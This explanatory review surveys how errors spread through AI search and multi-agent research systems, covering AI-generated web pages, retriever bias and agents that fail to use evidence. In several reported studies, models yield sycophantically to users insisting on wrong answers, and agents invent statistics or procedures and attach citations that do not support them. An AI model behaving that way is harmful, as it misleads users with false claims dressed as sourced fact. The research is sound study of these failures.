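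*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Most of this text may be accurate, but it can contain the same kinds of error as a chatbot's answer, with no sign that a chatbot wrote it.

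Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a prominent example. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that the company's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations, while readers can only suggest corrections. The site opened in October 2025 with 885,279 entries. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that it cited a smaller share of reliable sources than the English Wikipedia and a larger share of unreliable ones. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still found many errors but credited the site with turning up obscure facts.

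Other companies' assistants have used Grokipedia as a source. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* summarises a test by the Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times when answering more than a dozen questions. In one answer, the model repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial. Anthropic's Claude also cited the site on subjects such as petroleum production and Scottish ales.

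In the Guardian's tests, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, where fewer pages are available and an answer can depend on one source. It did not cite Grokipedia when prompted to repeat well-known falsehoods, such as those about the January 6 insurrection. OpenAI replied that its search is meant to draw on a broad range of public sources and that its citations let users see where information came from.

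Grokipedia remains a minor source overall. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an article on the public-relations trade site Everything-PR, reports that the marketing-data company Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

### Do search systems favour text written by models?

If search systems ranked model-written pages above human-written ones, assistants would retrieve model-written pages more often than their share of the web suggests. Several studies have reported this tendency, known as source bias, in dense retrievers, which compare the embeddings of a query and a passage.

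Xion and Nejdl (2026) investigated where retrievers' preference for LLM-generated text comes from in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They combined human-written passages and versions that Llama 2 had rewritten without changing the meaning into one collection, then recorded which version of the right passage a retriever ranked higher.

Before training on labelled search data, the retrievers had no shared preference between human and model-written text. One of them, Contriever, put the human version first for 23.5% of the questions in a large test set and the model's version first for 19.6%. After training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries matched with relevant passages, those figures were 25.9% and 32.5%. Another retriever, E5, favoured the model's text on one test set and human text on the other before the same training, and the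 model's text on both afterwards.

The preference therefore seems to come from training rather than from the design of dense retrievers. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that passages labelled as relevant tend to share surface features, that the retriever learns to use those features as a shortcut, and that model-written text happens to have them. Xion and Nejdl tested an older explanation, that retrievers favour text a language model can easily predict, and found that predictability matched relevance at a rate close to chance. Retrievers that match words instead of embeddings show no consistent preference, according to research reviewed in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

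These experiments compare two versions of the same content, so they show a preference for a writing style but don't test whether retrievers prefer falsehoods. Yu and colleagues varied the content as well. For each of their 1,000 questions, they started with the ten Google results and added 20 model-written pages one at a time, until these made up 67% of the collection. The added pages combined material from the original results and included keywords chosen to raise their search ranking. They eventually filled about 80% of the top ten results, whether a word-matching method or a language model did the ranking.

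Accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with the word-matching method and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. The added pages agreed with the reference answer more often than the originals did (67% against 52%), which may also help explain why they ranked so well. A system can thus come to depend almost entirely on model-written sources without a drop in accuracy that its operators would notice.

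Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with pages that a model had altered to mislead. The language-model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten. With the word-matching method, they made up 19% of the top ten by the end, but the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy fell by only 2.6 points.

This is far less damage than Zhu and colleagues found. One probable reason is that Yu and colleagues used questions with established answers and left the ten original pages in the collection, so correct pages competed with the false ones, whereas an invented chemistry keyword has no correct pages to retrieve. The misleading pages in Yu and colleagues' study were also less consistently false, since 38% of them still agreed with the reference answer.

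Studies find that working assistants often cite model-written pages, though the estimates vary widely. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified about 16% of the sources cited by generative search engines as AI-generated, and 27.8% of those cited by Microsoft's Copilot. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) put the share for ChatGPT at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. It counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-generated, and most of its questions asked for comparisons of things such as products and businesses, the type of question with the highest share. Both studies used software to detect AI text, and such software makes mistakes.

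It is less clear whether assistants are more likely to cite AI-generated pages once they have retrieved them. Druck and Smith found that AI-generated pages on the ordinary web were no more likely to be cited after controlling for quality. But *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Kakimov and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones at the same search rank. That study covered questions where a wrong answer could harm someone's health or finances.

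### From answer to web page and back

Together, these findings suggest that errors could circulate between language models and the web. Someone publishes text containing a model's error, a search engine returns the page, and another model repeats the error in an answer that someone may also publish.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop on the real web and found that model-written pages are common and that assistants cite them. In the Grokipedia case, an assistant repeated a false claim from such a page, and controlled experiments with planted documents show how readily an agent can accept one. Only simulations have shown what happens when answers repeatedly become new pages.

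Druck and Smith ran 1,528 of these. They began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question, and asked a model that question ten times. They then had the model expand one or more of its answers into articles, added the articles to its sources and repeated the process. In the most realistic version, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search.

In 79.6% of the simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. For questions that compared named things, this meant all ten mentioned the same ones. In answers about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one streamer went from appearing in half the answers to appearing in all of them, while another who had appeared frequently disappeared. The answers did not converge this way when the researchers added no new articles.

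A single article could start the process. In the version that replaced one source per round, the share of comparison questions with identical lists rose from 3% to 23% after one replacement. The model cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9%, against 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for human ones. A gap of about 26 points remained after adjusting for the model's own judgements of quality. The model may have favoured its own style, or articles that agreed with the answer it would have given anyway.

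These simulations measured variety and left out factual questions with one right answer. They also added no new human-written pages, though such pages would slow the process on the real web. A model would plausibly favour its own published mistakes in the same way, but Druck and Smith did not test this.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates the spread of false beliefs. Its agents could talk to one another, remember earlier exchanges and search a collection that included articles written by other agents. In tests with one small model, Qwen3-8B, a false belief reached 84% to 88% of the agents on average when they could search. Without search, it reached between 7% and 30%, even when they could talk. The agents' articles made up an unusually large share of the collection, so these figures are a poor guide to how false beliefs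 spread on the open web.

None of this work follows a real model's error through the whole loop and shows that the error grew. The bixonimania case comes close to completing the loop once, although people wrote the original hoax. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the invented research as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Until the journal retracted that paper, anyone checking whether the disease existed could find a medical article that treated it as real.

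## Why can a wrong answer survive after the right evidence is found?

A hybrid system can keep a wrong answer even when the correct page is available. Suppose the assistant has told the driver that she has 30 days to appeal, and she asks it to check. The search may miss the city's current page, or it may list the page but the assistant doesn't open it. The assistant may also read the correct deadline of 21 days and still repeat 30, or keep searching until it runs out of steps and give no answer. The driver gets no correction in any of these cases, but each failure needs a different fix.

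Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested these failures separately in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They collected wrong closed-book answers from several models, put each answer back into a conversation with the model that gave it, and controlled how much of the right evidence the model received.

The failures multiply. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) writes accuracy as the chance of retrieving the right document times the chance of using it once retrieved. The same reasoning extends to four steps. An agent that finds the right page 80% of the time, opens 80% of the right pages it finds, uses 80% of those it opens and then finishes 80% of the time gives a right answer only 41% of the time. A perfect search would raise this to 51%. (The formula leaves out right answers that a model gives without the page.)

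### How the test worked

The questions come from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 830 questions that each describe something through a chain of obscure clues. In one, the clues identify a US state and include its population growth and the year its governor married. The answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

Agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead of the live web. Annotators marked the documents that support each question's clues (6.1 on average) and, among those, the "gold documents" that contain the answer (2.9 on average). These annotations let researchers tell whether an agent ever found the answer. The collection also holds many pages on related subjects that do not help. The main difficulty is finding the right documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting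 documents, but 35% when it had to search for them with the better of two search methods.

Pagadala and colleagues used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen3.5, Nemotron, Gemma and gpt-oss. Each model first answered every question closed-book. If it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, that became its "earlier answer" to the question. The team then asked again, without search tools, and varied how the earlier answer appeared in the conversation:

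- a hedged guess by the assistant ("My best guess is X, but I'm not sure")
- a confident answer by the assistant ("The answer is X")
- an insisting user ("I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it")
- no earlier answer

The experiment also varied the evidence, giving the model no passages, neutral passages on the same subject, partial passages from supporting documents that lacked the answer, or complete passages that included the answer. The passages and their order stayed the same across wordings, so the evidence can't explain a difference in responses between two wordings. The experiment produced 26,665 responses to 709 questions.

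In separate experiments, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron ran their own searches. Each search returned five results with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open pages and had 20 rounds before a final request for an answer. The team observed both agents on 100 questions, then intervened in the search on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. The earlier answer was always hedged in these runs.

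### The search misses the source

On the 100 observed questions, Qwen3.5 repeated its earlier wrong answer 10% of the time and Nemotron 21%. When the earlier answer was not in the conversation, they gave the same wrong answers only 2% and 3% of the time, respectively. Nemotron's searches had not returned a gold document in any of the 21 cases where it repeated its answer. Qwen3.5's searches had returned a gold document in eight of its ten cases, but Qwen3.5 opened it in only three.

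The earlier answer did not clearly make the searches worse. Qwen3.5 found an average of 51% of the gold documents with it and 50% without it, while Nemotron found 31% with it and 25% without it. Accuracy also did not fall consistently. It rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron and fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5, but repeating a run of Qwen3.5 changed its accuracy by four points. On questions this hard, the earlier answer probably replaced other wrong answers more often than right ones.

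Missing the source is still the most common failure on this benchmark. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* examined six agents on all 830 questions, and for five of them, more than half of the errors came from never retrieving a gold document. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. All six used the same search engine, so the difference in retrieval came from the queries they wrote.

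Returning more results per search may do little to correct a wrong answer. Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results from 5 to 20 while keeping the wrong earlier answer in the conversation. The agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the gold documents, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0), so a modest gain or loss is still possible. The agents opened gold documents no more often than before, which suggests that they did not read the additional pages.

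Better search did help in Chen and colleagues' tests, where replacing a word-matching method with one based on embeddings raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. The two findings may differ because the agents saw different amounts of text with each search result. Chen and colleagues gave their agents the first 512 tokens of every result. For 86.5% of questions, that much of at least one gold document included the answer, so an agent that found the page usually saw the answer too. With a 500-character preview, an agent more often has to open the page to find the answer.

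A failed search can also make a model miss a question it could have answered without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every supporting document from BrowseComp-Plus and counted a question as solved if a model got it right in at least one of four attempts. The models solved 26.1% of questions on average without searching, but only 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents, probably because they followed irrelevant results instead of keeping an answer they already had.

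### The agent sees the source but doesn't open it

Pagadala and colleagues tested whether agents read what the search returns by placing a gold document at the top of the first list of results. The document had its usual title and preview, and the agent was free to ignore it. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for runs without the earlier answer, then for runs with it.

| Search results | Agent | A gold document appeared in the results | Agent opened a page that settled the question |
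|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Qwen3.5 | 44% / 44% | 24% / 32% |
| | Nemotron | 42% / 31% | 19% / 8% |
| Gold document placed first | Qwen3.5 | 100% / 100% | 40% / 36% |
| | Nemotron | 100% / 100% | 38% / 46% |

The agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs, even with the right page at the top of the list. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 points for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

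Li and Zhao (2026) found the same problem in a different task in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*. Their agent had to identify a research paper from a description, and they recorded whether the right paper appeared in the search results and whether the agent then tried to look inside it. They compared searching with the whole question against searching with short keywords on 540 questions.

| Outcome | Whole question | Keywords |
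|---|---|---|
| Right paper identified | 96 (18%) | 133 (25%) |
| Wrong, paper neither shown nor inspected | 333 (62%) | 64 (12%) |
| Wrong, paper shown but not inspected | 67 (12%) | 277 (51%) |
| Wrong, paper inspected | 44 (8%) | 66 (12%) |

Keywords eliminated most of the failures to find the paper, but accuracy rose by only seven points because most of those questions then failed at the next step. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never inspected it in 83 of 175 cases. Some of those answers were still right, since a title and abstract can be enough to recognise a paper.

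Li and Zhao then made the agent look inside at least one unread paper after each search. It made 27.4% more inspection calls, but inspected the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, as the agent gained 60 correct answers and lost 60 others. Making an agent read more helps little if it picks the wrong papers. Li and Zhao could not confirm that the same version of the model ran in every condition, and they had put the target papers in the collection, so these differences may be larger or smaller in ordinary search.

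Pagadala and colleagues also removed the need to open a page by putting the decisive passage in the agent's instructions before it began. Accuracy was 51.0 points higher than with a neutral passage for Qwen3.5 (95% confidence interval 35.4 to 66.0) and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron (7.7 to 40.0). Compared with merely placing the gold document first in the results, accuracy was 34.7 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 18.0 points higher for Nemotron, although the interval for Nemotron extends down to zero. These estimates are rough because they rest on 25 or 26 questions and on passages that a model, not a person, had reviewed. Even so, they make it fairly clear that much of the loss occurs after the search lists a page but before the model sees its text.

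### The agent reads the source but keeps the old answer

In the experiment without search tools, which shows how models respond once they have the text, correction depended mostly on the evidence. When the conversation contained a confident earlier answer and the model committed to an answer, it repeated the earlier one 95% of the time with no evidence, 82% with neutral passages, 53% with partial passages and 9% with complete ones.

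Most of that last 9% came from one model. The next table gives accuracy with complete passages, with the change in percentage points from the condition with no earlier answer in brackets.

| Model | Questions | No earlier answer | Confident assistant | Insisting user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 93.7% | 93.7% (0.0) | 90.2% (−3.5) |
| Gemma | 542 | 96.5% | 95.4% (−1.1) | 94.1% (−2.4) |
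| gpt-oss | 493 | 94.9% | 92.9% (−2.0) | 82.4% (−12.6) |
| Nemotron | 523 | 73.2% | 57.2% (−16.1) | 40.3% (−32.9) |

Nemotron answered 383 questions correctly from the passages alone, but it returned to its old wrong answer on 82 of them after a confident assistant turn and on 166 when the user insisted. The second result is an example of sycophancy, which means moving an answer towards what the user believes without good evidence. But the first involved no pressure from a user, so sycophancy can't be the whole explanation.

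The model gpt-oss lost accuracy differently. It answered 468 questions correctly from the passages alone, but failed to answer 67 of them correctly when the user insisted. Of those 67, it abstained on 34, repeated the old answer on 19, gave another wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on 2. For the driver, "I can't confirm that" is better than a false "yes, 30 days", but it still leaves out the correct answer, which was in the passages. Some of the abstentions may have occurred because the user asked the model to confirm a claim that the passages did not support.

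The insisting user and the confident assistant differ in both speaker and wording, so the design cannot separate the effects of the two. The search experiments provide a partial check by having the user and the assistant state the wrong answer in the same hedged words. The agents repeated it equally often on average (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −6.0 to 6.0), though Qwen3.5 followed the user somewhat more often and Nemotron followed the assistant more often. The forceful wording may therefore matter more than the speaker, but nobody has tested this with the insisting sentence.

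An earlier answer can also cause errors when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. Gemma justifiably abstained on 383 questions when it had neutral passages and no earlier answer. It gave its old wrong answer on 160 of those questions when it had the same passages but a confident assistant turn had already stated that answer.

Models may be less likely to repeat a wrong answer when the evidence against it is clearer. In a small side study, five models read a hedged wrong answer followed by short excerpts that directly settled the question. None of their 90 responses repeated the wrong answer, and in a follow-up with two of the models, one of 66 did. In the main experiment, where the passages could run to 3,000 words, Nemotron repeated a hedged answer 7.5% of the time. The side study began with only nine questions, so the choice of questions could also explain the difference.

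All four models are open-weight, and the team ran compressed versions of at least three of them. The results differ too much between Gemma and Nemotron to infer a figure for a commercial assistant.

### The agent never gives an answer

Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start in 51 of its search runs but answered correctly in only 21 of them. In 19 of the 51, it used all 20 search rounds and then returned no text, even when the final request offered no tools. It was right 89% of the time when it had the same passages and questions but no search tool. Qwen3.5 did about as well with the tool as without it.

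The team switched off both models' extended reasoning and capped response length in these runs, and either setting might have made the empty answers more common. The scoring program also counted a few right answers as missing because it did not recognise Nemotron's answer line in bold. Accepting bold text raised the number of right answers from 21 to 25.

In a separate check, a scoring error made it look as if a small model had failed to correct an earlier wrong answer. The scoring program marked 154 of 400 responses right when the conversation contained no earlier wrong answer, and none of 400 when it did. In fact, all 800 responses contained the right answer. Many ended with a source marker that the instructions had asked for, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. The model added the marker more often when the conversation contained the wrong answer, so more of those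 responses were marked wrong.

Other agents fail to finish too. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight research agent, ended without an answer on 38.0% of questions. This nearly always happened because accumulated text overflowed its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Search snippets made up 85% of the accumulated text. Across the six agents, wrong runs were about two to three times as long as right ones, but 48% to 64% of the wrong runs never found a gold document. Long searches are therefore often a symptom of failure rather than its cause. But agents also kept searching after they had found the answer, and 58% to 74% of searches after the first gold document added no new evidence.

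Agents can keep searching even when they recognize that the results are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with paragraphs about unrelated questions. When asked about each result, the models called the replacements useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents then answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When forced to answer there, it got 114 right, so on those questions it had been searching for facts it could already supply.

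Giving the agents more information did not reliably fix this. When the smaller models were told they had eight actions, they tended to answer on the eighth, and when Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the models tended to answer on the sixteenth. Stating a stopping rule in the instructions helped only partly at best. Enforcing the rule from outside the model worked. After five useless results in a row, the agent was left with no option except answering, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over working and failing searches.

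Stopping at the right moment matters in ordinary searches too, although searching too long usually wastes effort rather than causing a wrong answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examined Search-R1, a model trained to search, on 200 questions. The model made 27.3% of its searches when it could already have answered correctly. It kept searching on 60 questions and still gave the right answer, but on 10 others it had the right answer earlier and ended with a wrong one.

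Whether further searching is excessive depends on its purpose. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as using resources out of proportion to the gain in correctness, and notes that a medical question can justify more searching than a casual one.

Agents can also stop too soon. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) built a checker that identifies the facts a question requires and ends the search once the retrieved text supports them all. They tested it on two small agents. The smaller one reached its search limit on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the test set, and the checker cut its searches by 2% to 18% with little or no loss of accuracy. The larger one nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before the checker had found support for every fact. When Roh and Han made it continue on 511 such questions from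 one test set, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

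## Do errors grow as they pass from one agent to the next?

In a deep research system, each agent that rewrites a claim can introduce an error. Suppose five agents in a row each introduce errors into 5% of the claims they handle, independently of one another, and none corrects earlier errors. About 77% of the claims (0.95⁵) would then remain correct, and the report would be wrong on the other 23%.

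Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption about the five agents | Claims intact at the end |
|---|---|
| Their errors are independent and nobody repairs them | 77% |
| They all spoil the same claims | 95% |
| No two of them spoil the same claim | 75% |
| A check after each agent restores half of the claims it has just spoiled | 88% |
| Each agent also repairs 20% of the claims that reach it already spoiled | 85% |

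If agents make errors independently of one another, the total number of wrong claims is close to the highest it can be. Agents that run on the same model may introduce errors into the same difficult claims, which would leave fewer wrong claims in total. But a checker that shares their weakness will probably miss those errors too.

Later repairs matter most in long chains. If each agent spoils 5% of the intact claims it receives and no agent repairs any, only 36% of claims are intact after 20 agents. If each agent also repairs 20% of the spoiled claims it receives, the share of intact claims levels off at 80%. The break-even formula for search, r/(r + h), gives this limit, where r is the repair rate (20%) and h is the damage rate (5%).

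Agents in research systems leave out much of what they read, so these systems are not simple chains. A false note does no harm to the report if the orchestrator never uses it, but it can make several sentences wrong if the orchestrator uses it repeatedly.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured where errors enter Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source entries on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. In all three, searchers shorten the retrieved pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

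The test covers one run of one agent at a time. It collects everything the agent received and everything it wrote, and assumes that what it received was correct. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, then takes a sentence the agent wrote and works through four questions:

1. Do the inputs fully support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
2. Do they still support it without the passages that carry no citation? If not, the error is uncited input reliance.
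3. Does the sentence have a citation of its own? If not, the error is an uncited output.
4. Does the sentence carry the citations of the passages it needs? If not, the error is insufficient citations.

In one uncited output, AI-Q's orchestrator paraphrased a researcher agent's note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the link to the letter. In another case, the citations were insufficient. A researcher agent wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income, but cited only a press release that did not contain the percentage. The agent had taken the percentage from other documents it had read.

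An agent that accurately repeats a false note passes this test, so the test detects only the errors each agent introduces, not those it inherits. Snippets copied word for word from a page get a simpler test of whether the whole page supports them, because a passage can mislead out of context.

The team traced errors in the final report to their origin, starting with sentences that the cited sources did not support. It tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had made an error, the team attributed the unsupported sentence to it and stopped. Otherwise, the team followed the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and tested that agent, continuing until it found an error or reached a web page.

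The team sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 research tasks. The last column of the table shows the share of errors they traced to each source.

| System | Agent | Model or service | Samples with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
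| | Searcher (summaries) | Tavily | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Searcher (snippets) | Tavily | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Searcher (snippets) | Exa, GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
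| | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

These rates are approximate. When people judged 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automatic test gave the same verdict on 76% of them.

The agents made far fewer mistakes when they summarised one page than when they combined several. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of MS-Agent's models, made a mistake in 0.9% of sampled sentences from its single-page summaries. AI-Q's search service summarises up to three pages at once, and 62.0% of its sampled sentences had a mistake. A single-page summary has only one possible source, so the model can't cite the wrong one. But gpt-oss-20b made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarised single pages, so the choice of model still matters.

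The kind of mistake also differed between agents. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes and 31% of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's mistakes and none of the orchestrator's. In TrajectoryKit, which runs the same small model throughout, most mistakes at every stage were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality.

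Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent hallucinated less because they used stronger models, not because they came later in the system, but the team did not test this by swapping models between roles. Some of MS-Agent's citation errors occurred because its agents cite one another's notes by internal codes, and the final report sometimes kept those codes instead of replacing them with links.

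### Why AI-Q's orchestrator gets most of the blame

AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as its researcher, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. This is mainly because the orchestrator writes every sentence of the report, while a researcher's mistake affects the report only if the orchestrator uses it.

AI-Q's cited sources fully supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation (its citation recall), so about 41 of every 100 such claims failed. The orchestrator made a mistake in about 31 of every 100 sampled sentences. If each of those mistakes caused a claim to fail, the orchestrator would account for about three-quarters of the failures, though this estimate doesn't trace individual failures to their causes.

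The researcher's mistakes had less effect than their number suggests. They appeared in 70.8% of the sentences in its notes, so if the other 69 sentences had drawn on those notes at random, about 49 more claims would have failed, but only about 10 did. The orchestrator may have picked the better-supported material. Some of the mistakes may also have been harmless, because the test compares a note with what the researcher had read, whereas citation recall compares the report with the full source pages. A detail an agent adds from memory may still appear on the source page. For example, the orchestrator added details to a claim about a Japanese food-safety study that were missing from its inputs but partly present in the article it cited.

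The tracing rule also shifts blame towards the orchestrator. Suppose a researcher agent invents a figure and gives it a link, and the orchestrator repeats the figure without the link. The tracing stops at the orchestrator's uncited output, so the error is attributed to the orchestrator and the researcher's invention is not counted. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and the share that began with the orchestrator could be much lower. Leung and colleagues attributed each error to the earliest fault, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

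When the orchestrator passed its test, the tracing could follow an error further back. In one case, a search summary included the claim that a new office of the US Space Force would feed data on objects near the Moon into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned such a plan. A researcher repeated the claim with two links from the search, and the orchestrator repeated it in the report with three links. The links led to real articles that did not support the claim. The error had not grown, but the added links made it look better supported.

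In another case, a researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a computer cluster on Google's cloud service on a schedule, including commands that did not exist, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator's summary kept the citation but reduced the procedure to a vague mention of "managed capabilities", which removed the invented commands, the easiest part to check.

### Two fixes for AI-Q

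Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the original search snippets from the pages the notes cited. The researchers still influenced which pages the orchestrator saw, but it no longer relied on their wording. The second added one instruction for the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The team tested each change separately on 50 tasks. The table gives percentages for recall and precision, with standard errors after the ± signs.

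| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Recall rose by about 5 points with either change. If the results for each version were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5 to 6 points, so the gains could easily be due to chance. All versions answered the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but the team does not report one. The choice of tasks made at least as much difference as the fixes, since the original system's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 tasks and 64.5% on all 50. The evidence that the snippets improved precision is somewhat better, since the gain of 6.5 points is 1.8 times its standard error.

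The breakdown of errors is a clearer sign that the instruction had an effect. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds, such as incomplete citations, made up a larger share. The orchestrator seems to have added citations more often, but not always correctly.

The researcher's share of the blame rose from 14.8% to 23.0% after the instruction. Some of this increase may come from researchers' errors that the orchestrator's missing citations had hidden. The researcher's share would also rise if the orchestrator made fewer errors.

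Replacing the notes with snippets hardly changed the quality score, so the researchers' rewriting seems to have added little that the score measures. Removing a rewriting step may therefore limit errors with little loss of measured quality, but this experiment is too small to establish how well it works.

### What do the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure?

Errors may also depend on how a system connects its agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work. In a decentralized team,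 the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents communicate directly to some extent.

The study's often-cited finding is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized agents by 4.4. These factors do not measure wrong answers, so an independent team does not necessarily get 17 times as many tasks wrong as a single agent.

The latest version, from April 2026, defines two kinds of error amplification. The task-level factor is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on the logs of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. Kim and colleagues add to the confusion by also writing that independent teams propagate errors to 17.2 times the baseline.

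The task-level factors in this table follow from the success rates in the paper:

| Design | Tasks solved | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The paper's text gives a task-level factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than most of these values. Either way, the effect on wrong answers is far smaller than a factor of 17.2.

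The teams in this study also could not have failed 17.2 times as many tasks as the single agents. No team can fail more than 100% of tasks, so the single agents would have had to fail at most 5.8%. They failed 53% on average, which limits the factor to 1.9. On the set of tasks where they did best, they still failed 37%, which limits it to 2.7.

The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. The paper describes it in words but gives no formula. It can't refer to total work, because independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent. It is also unclear how coordination failures could be highest in independent teams, which do not coordinate and for which the paper reports a coordination failure rate of 0%. In the paper's statistical model, the factor did not predict success on its own (p = 0.66), although it had some predictive value in combination with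 the single agent's success rate (p = 0.02).

A team's design still affected accuracy, but the effect depended on the task. A centralized team raised success on financial research from 35% to 63% because its agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent solved 57% and every team did worse, with the independent team solving only 17%. Those tasks require steps in a fixed order. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the materials, while a team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents and used up its budget on messages.

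On *BrowseComp-Plus*, the search benchmark that Pagadala and colleagues also used, debate raised success from 31.8% to 34.7%. A centralized team did about as well as a single agent, and an independent team solved about a third fewer questions. Adding searchers without comparing their findings therefore made results worse, at least when the searchers shared a fixed budget.

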